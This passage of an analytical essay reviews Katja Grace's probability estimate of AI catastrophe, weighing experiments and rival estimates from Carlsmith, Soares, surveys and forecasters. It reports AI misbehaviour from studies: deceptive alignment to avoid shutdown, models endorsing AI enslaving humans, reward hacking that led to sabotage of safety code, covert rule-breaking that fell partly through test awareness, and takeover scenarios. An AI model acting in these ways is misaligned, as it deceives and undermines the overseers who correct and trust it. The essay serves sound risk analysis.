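Grace's remaining worry was that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal. Training data are finite, and many different goals would produce the same good behavior on them. The AI's behavior would reveal which goal it had learned only in situations the training data didn't cover.

Deceptive alignment is the worst case. One system might recognize cats because it values recognizing cats, while another does so because it understands that people will then keep running it, which it wants for some other reason. Both do equally well in training, so further training won't remove the second system's other values, which can drift almost anywhere. Grace called this "a pretty important argument that I don't understand very well" and said she would look into it next. She thought people might learn enough about the insides of AI systems to tell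 whether they were being tricked, though that seemed difficult.

Researchers have since run experiments on what goals training instills. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected subset of questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

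This evidence raises the 50% estimate a little. The same code had very different effects depending on the apparent reason for writing it, so trainers can easily teach something broader than they meant to. But the researchers chose the harmful examples deliberately, and most of the answers were still fine.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to ordinary practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also did worse things that nobody had rewarded. When given code for AI safety research to work on, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in conversation, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked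 as an agent, which is the pattern Grace feared from finite training data.

That result is a stronger reason than the first to raise the 50% estimate. The researchers also found a partial remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it kept cheating, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. Bad goals may therefore be common when training is careless but much rarer when developers know what to look for.

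Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to train away covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They taught two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about written principles against it. In 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

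This experiment lowers the 50% estimate, but by less than the drop from 13% to 0.4% suggests. After the training, the models mentioned more often in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert action, so some of the improvement may be specific to tests. A deceptively aligned system would also do well in such tests.

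## Objections and new estimates, 2023 to 2026

Grace hoped that listeners would find mistakes in her numbers and make better ones, but few did so where she had posted the talk. By December 2025 the transcript had 76 points on the EA Forum, where points are a weighted count of readers' votes, and four comments. The comments form one conversation, which starts with the wedding planner and moves on to how much freedom people should give AI agents. Nobody in it disputes the 19% or offers another figure. The calculation has therefore had little public testing, and the best objections to it are still the ones Grace raised on stage. But she mainly wanted people to think for themselves, and she reported that listeners felt more able to.

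### The objections Grace raised herself

One objection was that Grace's concepts were vague. When Nathan Young interviewed her after the talk, he wanted to know how often AI agents would end up controlling most resources, including any their tools controlled. He called her wording of the question the best he had heard, but still pretty vague, and asked his readers for a better one. He and Grace found a more concrete test for the level of AI capability, which was running a civil service department with far fewer staff. Young liked this example because such a department does many different jobs, from paying out cash to settling tax disputes. Vague concepts allow two people to estimate 50% and mean different things, though they don't push estimates up or down.

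Grace also suspected that the people who collected the arguments had been more eager to explain the danger than to check it. Joe Carlsmith had a similar worry about his own work. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he noted that the people he discussed the subject with most were heavily selected for being concerned about it. He tried to adjust his numbers for this, but only vaguely. A more precise adjustment seems difficult, because nobody knows how many good counterarguments are missing.

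Grace didn't count worlds as doomed if a few AI agents with bad goals existed but hadn't won. Carlsmith gives a reason to think such worlds are worse than ordinary insecurity. If AI systems with long-term goals take a share of power against people's wishes, they will have a motive and continuing opportunities to take more. Leaving these worlds out would be reasonable in an estimate that stopped at 2040, but it is harder to defend in one with no end date, which should include later disasters. Grace's 19% is therefore probably somewhat low by her own definition of doom.

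### The multiple stage fallacy

Grace said her argument probably committed the multiple stage fallacy, though she guessed that this was fine. Yudkowsky named the fallacy in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a post he wrote while Donald Trump was winning the 2016 Republican primaries. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver had listed six things Trump would have to do to get the nomination and given each a 50% chance, which made the nomination about 2% likely. By the time Trump had done four of them, the same reasoning put his chance at 25%, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

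Yudkowsky thought estimates like this go wrong in several ways. People judge a late step by how the world looks to them now, when they should imagine a world in which every earlier step has happened. If Trump had got through four stages, Silver's picture of the race was probably wrong, and the fifth stage should have looked much easier. People also forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome that don't require every step on the list. Finally, they avoid very high probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into more steps, since ten steps at 80% each come to 11%.

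His worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people who were frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He had also wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is really hard to imagine having been surprised several times in a row, but he still thought the method was good. He said that businesses use it to predict how many potential customers will buy something, and that it does much better than guessing the total. That comparison is a little generous, because a business can measure each step on its past customers, while there are no past AI catastrophes to measure.

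Carlsmith's estimate is also a chain, with each probability conditional on the premises before it. By 2070:

1. People can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
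4. Some of the deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He expected the charge of fallacy and answered it in the report. He pointed out that condensing an argument into fewer steps can hide how many things it needs to be true, and that some outcomes do require many. He redid the estimate with three premises, then again by estimating the chance that all goes well, and the risk came out at about 5% each time. The agreement is weak evidence, because he had tried to make his answers consistent. He agreed with the critics that the argument neglected some routes to catastrophe. Since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being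 true, he treated the 5% as a lower bound and would have added a percentage point or two.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, put his own numbers on the three-premise version and got 77%. He gave the premises roughly 85%, 95% and 95%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%, 35% and 20%. Both used the same number of steps, so that can't explain the gap. They differ most over the last premise, whether badly aligned systems would go on to disempower humanity. Soares thought 77% was a bit low, partly because he hadn't allowed properly for the fallacy.

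A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages and got a 2.6% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, defending the method by saying that each stage was conditional on the earlier ones. Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that calling the stages conditional isn't enough. Bentham's Bulldog had appealed to general uncertainty about each step, and Harms gave an example of how this can mislead. In Harms's example, someone who knows nothing about 2093 decides that a 99% chance of surviving AI that year sounds reasonable. If they do this for every year of a century, they will conclude that AI has a 63% chance of killing everyone. The fallacy can therefore inflate an estimate of doom as easily as shrink one.

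The objection doesn't apply to most of Grace's calculation, at least in the version that fits her 14%. That version adds the thinking that agents do for themselves to the thinking they capture from tools, so another route to bad outcomes would raise the total. Middling guesses don't push the answer towards zero either, because she weighs the share for bad futures against a share for good futures, which she also guessed. If caution makes both shares too small, it isn't obvious whether her estimate ends up too high or too low.

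The point about conditioning does apply. High inputs probably tend to occur together, so if her better model drew them independently, its 27% was probably too low. The talk clearly multiplies probabilities only once, in the step from 27% to 18%, and a single multiplication can't produce much of the error Yudkowsky had in mind.

### Young's probability tree

The interview with Young is more exposed, because there every stage has to happen:

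0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.925 = 0.146

The first four factors are Grace's answers on capable AI by 2040, control by agents, the agents' success and bad goals. The last factor accounts for policy, which has a 25% chance of removing 30% of the badness and so reduces the risk by 7.5%.

Grace doubled her figure for bad goals because the results seemed too low, which was a sensible defence against the fallacy. But an overall impression doesn't show which input to change. Raising the chance of capable AI by 2040 from 50% to 100% would have had the same effect on the total, but it would have been a very different claim.

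Her spoken answers differ slightly from the tree in other places. She gave a 0.1% to 10% chance of something happening very fast. If that didn't happen, she said, there was maybe an 80% chance that AI agents much smarter than people would take all the power in the long run. The tree uses 90%, perhaps because it assumes that agents already control most of the resources. Using 80% instead would make the total 13%.

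In the slow takeover she described, nobody violates anyone's property rights. AI agents earn money because they are good at their work, or people leave decisions to them because they decide better. Some of those people may be unhappy about it. For example, a company might know that an AI marketing system is dodgy but still have to use it because its competitors do.

Young's published list of outcomes contains a slip. The possibilities are supposed to cover everything without overlapping, but they add up to 112%:

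| Outcome by 2040 | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good but falls short of the civil service test | 50% | 50% |
| Very capable AI, but agents don't control most of it | 15% | 15% |
| Powerful agents block one another | 4% | 3.5% |
| Agents with acceptable goals succeed | 16% | 15.8% |
| Policy prevents a bad outcome | 12% | 1.2% |
| Doom | 15% | 14.6% |

The 12% is almost certainly a misplaced decimal point. It would mislead anyone who reads the list as Grace's opinion of policy, because her answers imply that policy prevents disaster in about one world in 85, not one in eight. Her answers may also underestimate the effect of policy, since a ten-year delay would push many disasters past 2040, and a probability tree that ends in that year should count them as avoided.

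The estimates in the interview and the talk are also hard to reconcile. A 15% chance of doom by 2040 and a 19% chance of doom ever leave only about four percentage points for all the time after 2040. Yet Grace thought there was an even chance that the AI in question wouldn't exist by then. If it were certain to arrive eventually and equally dangerous whenever it came, the total would be about 29%. Perhaps she thought a late arrival would be much safer. More likely, these are two rough guesses that she never tried to make consistent.

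### What other people's numbers count

Carlsmith's deadline is 30 years later than Young's, and other estimates also differ in who made them and how. In autumn 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. In August 2026 the blogger Liam Robins published a stepwise estimate on the EA Forum, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026), which gives every input.

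| Estimate | What counts as doom | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace's talk | AI causes extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects | No limit | 19% |
| Grace's interview with Young | AI agents achieve bad goals | 2040 | 15% |
| Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, with catastrophic results | 2070 | 5%, later over 10% |
| AI Impacts survey | Extremely bad long-run effects of advanced AI, such as extinction | No limit | Over 10%, according to roughly 40% of respondents |
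| Summit survey | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25% |
| Robins | Not fixed; extinction, or perhaps also an irreversible turn for the worse | About 2050 | 42%, or 17% after deferring to forecasters |

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the figure for the AI Impacts survey. The figure implies that the typical researcher gave a probability of 10% or less, well below Grace's estimate, even though neither the survey question nor her estimate had a deadline.

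The summit's 25% looks higher than Grace's 19% and also has a deadline, but the summit's question didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Others pointed out that humans could permanently lose power without the future being bad. Grace would not count that as doom if people's long-run hopes still came true. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The organizers acknowledged that people who work on these risks are likely to rate them highly.

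When asked where the field should put more effort, 43 of the summit's 59 respondents chose AI-enabled takeover by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents overall leaned slightly towards less work on the risk of takeover by misaligned AI. These answers concern which work is neglected, so they don't show that respondents think takeover by humans is more likely. Still, they are in tension with Grace's total, which attributes all but about one percentage point to bad AI agents.

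Field also surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that people could just turn it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The rest saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. In Grace's formula, the share of systems that are agents has only a modest effect by itself. Field's clusters suggest that it seems so decisive in debate because people who change their minds about agents would probably change several other inputs as well. However, only about 10% of those invited took part, and the clusters are correlations, so they don't show which belief comes first.

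Robins took his steps from the debate host Liron Shapira, who lists claims such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and argues that anyone who rejects doom must accept at least one. Robins gave each claim a probability. The chance that all the relevant ones fail, leaving a misaligned AI that nobody stops, is 33%:

0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.99 = 0.33

Robins's model, like Grace's, adds probabilities as well as multiplying them. Based on his inputs, his total of 42% includes nine points from another 47% of worlds, where AI far beyond human ability arrives but doesn't pose that threat, for instance because people have aligned it. He gives those worlds a 20% chance of not finding peace.

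He then gave 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, whose median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. This lowered his estimate to 17.42%. With the 80% weight he had used a year earlier, it would have been 9%. The superforecasters were estimating the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, so their figure excludes a peaceful loss of the future, which Grace would count as doom.

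The case for deferring to superforecasters is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Robins notes that superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal performance that AI achieved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The weighting happened to put his final number close to Grace's.

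### Grace's later versions

In the talk, Grace told people to consider other arguments before settling on a total. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) later summarized each argument in a few lines, with counterarguments to each. The first is the argument from the talk. Another is that AI could speed up events until people can't react in time, as in the later stages of a game of Tetris. Another doesn't depend on AI being misaligned, only on people having different values. A utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian may agree about policy today, but if AI gave one of them unlimited power, the others might regard the result as a catastrophe.

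Grace and Young warn that several of the ten arguments describe the same disaster in different terms or rely on the same evidence, so giving each a probability and adding them up would not produce a valid total. The list is more useful for finding missing scenarios and for partly correcting the one-sided collection of arguments that Grace had complained about.

Grace returned to the talk's argument in an essay of 25 April 2026, which she illustrated with her pictures from the talk. She replaced the term "agents" with "new guys". As in the talk, she worried less about any single change than about all of them together, because the new thinking "seems likely to mostly fall in the hands of the new guys".

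"Mostly" is a larger share than her 2023 inputs imply. In the reconstruction of her 14%, agents direct about 28% of AI thinking towards their own ends. Adding the work they do for people raises the figure to only 42%. If agents directed 60% of AI thinking to their own ends and half their goals were still bad, bad goals would get 30% of it, about twice the share in the talk. She may have been writing loosely, but the essay suggests that she had become more pessimistic about this step.

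A week later, in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (2026) recommended a podcast episode that the journalist Ben Bradford had based on her case for AI risk. She admitted that she kept putting off writing a short account of her own. Neither that post nor the other two she wrote that spring gives a probability.

*AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026), posted between those two, departs furthest from the talk. Grace argues that people who can't compete with AI for jobs won't be able to compete in politics, persuasion or investment either. If powerful AI agents have their own agendas, she writes, "those agendas will win out", whether in one crushing step or "in a trillion small familiar ways". She was less sure in 2023, when she lowered the chance of doom by about a third even where more thinking went toward bad futures than good ones,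 partly because AI systems might not be able to own anything.

A partial answer to that earlier doubt, given in the 2026 post, is that owning property helps people less if they no longer understand what to do with it. The 2024 list illustrates the problem with the child king Henry VI, who had the crown but depended on far more competent advisers. This answer is good when owners must rely on AI for every decision, but weaker while they can get advice from rival systems and dismiss the ones they distrust, a possibility also on the 2024 list.

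If Grace now thought that bad goals always win once more of the thinking serves them, and changed nothing else, her 18% would become 27%. The post doesn't commit her to that view, because its claim is about agents that are already powerful. For agents that controlled most AI resources, she had given Young a figure of 90% in the earlier interview. She also still allows for AI that cares about people, whose agenda could win without ruining anyone's future.
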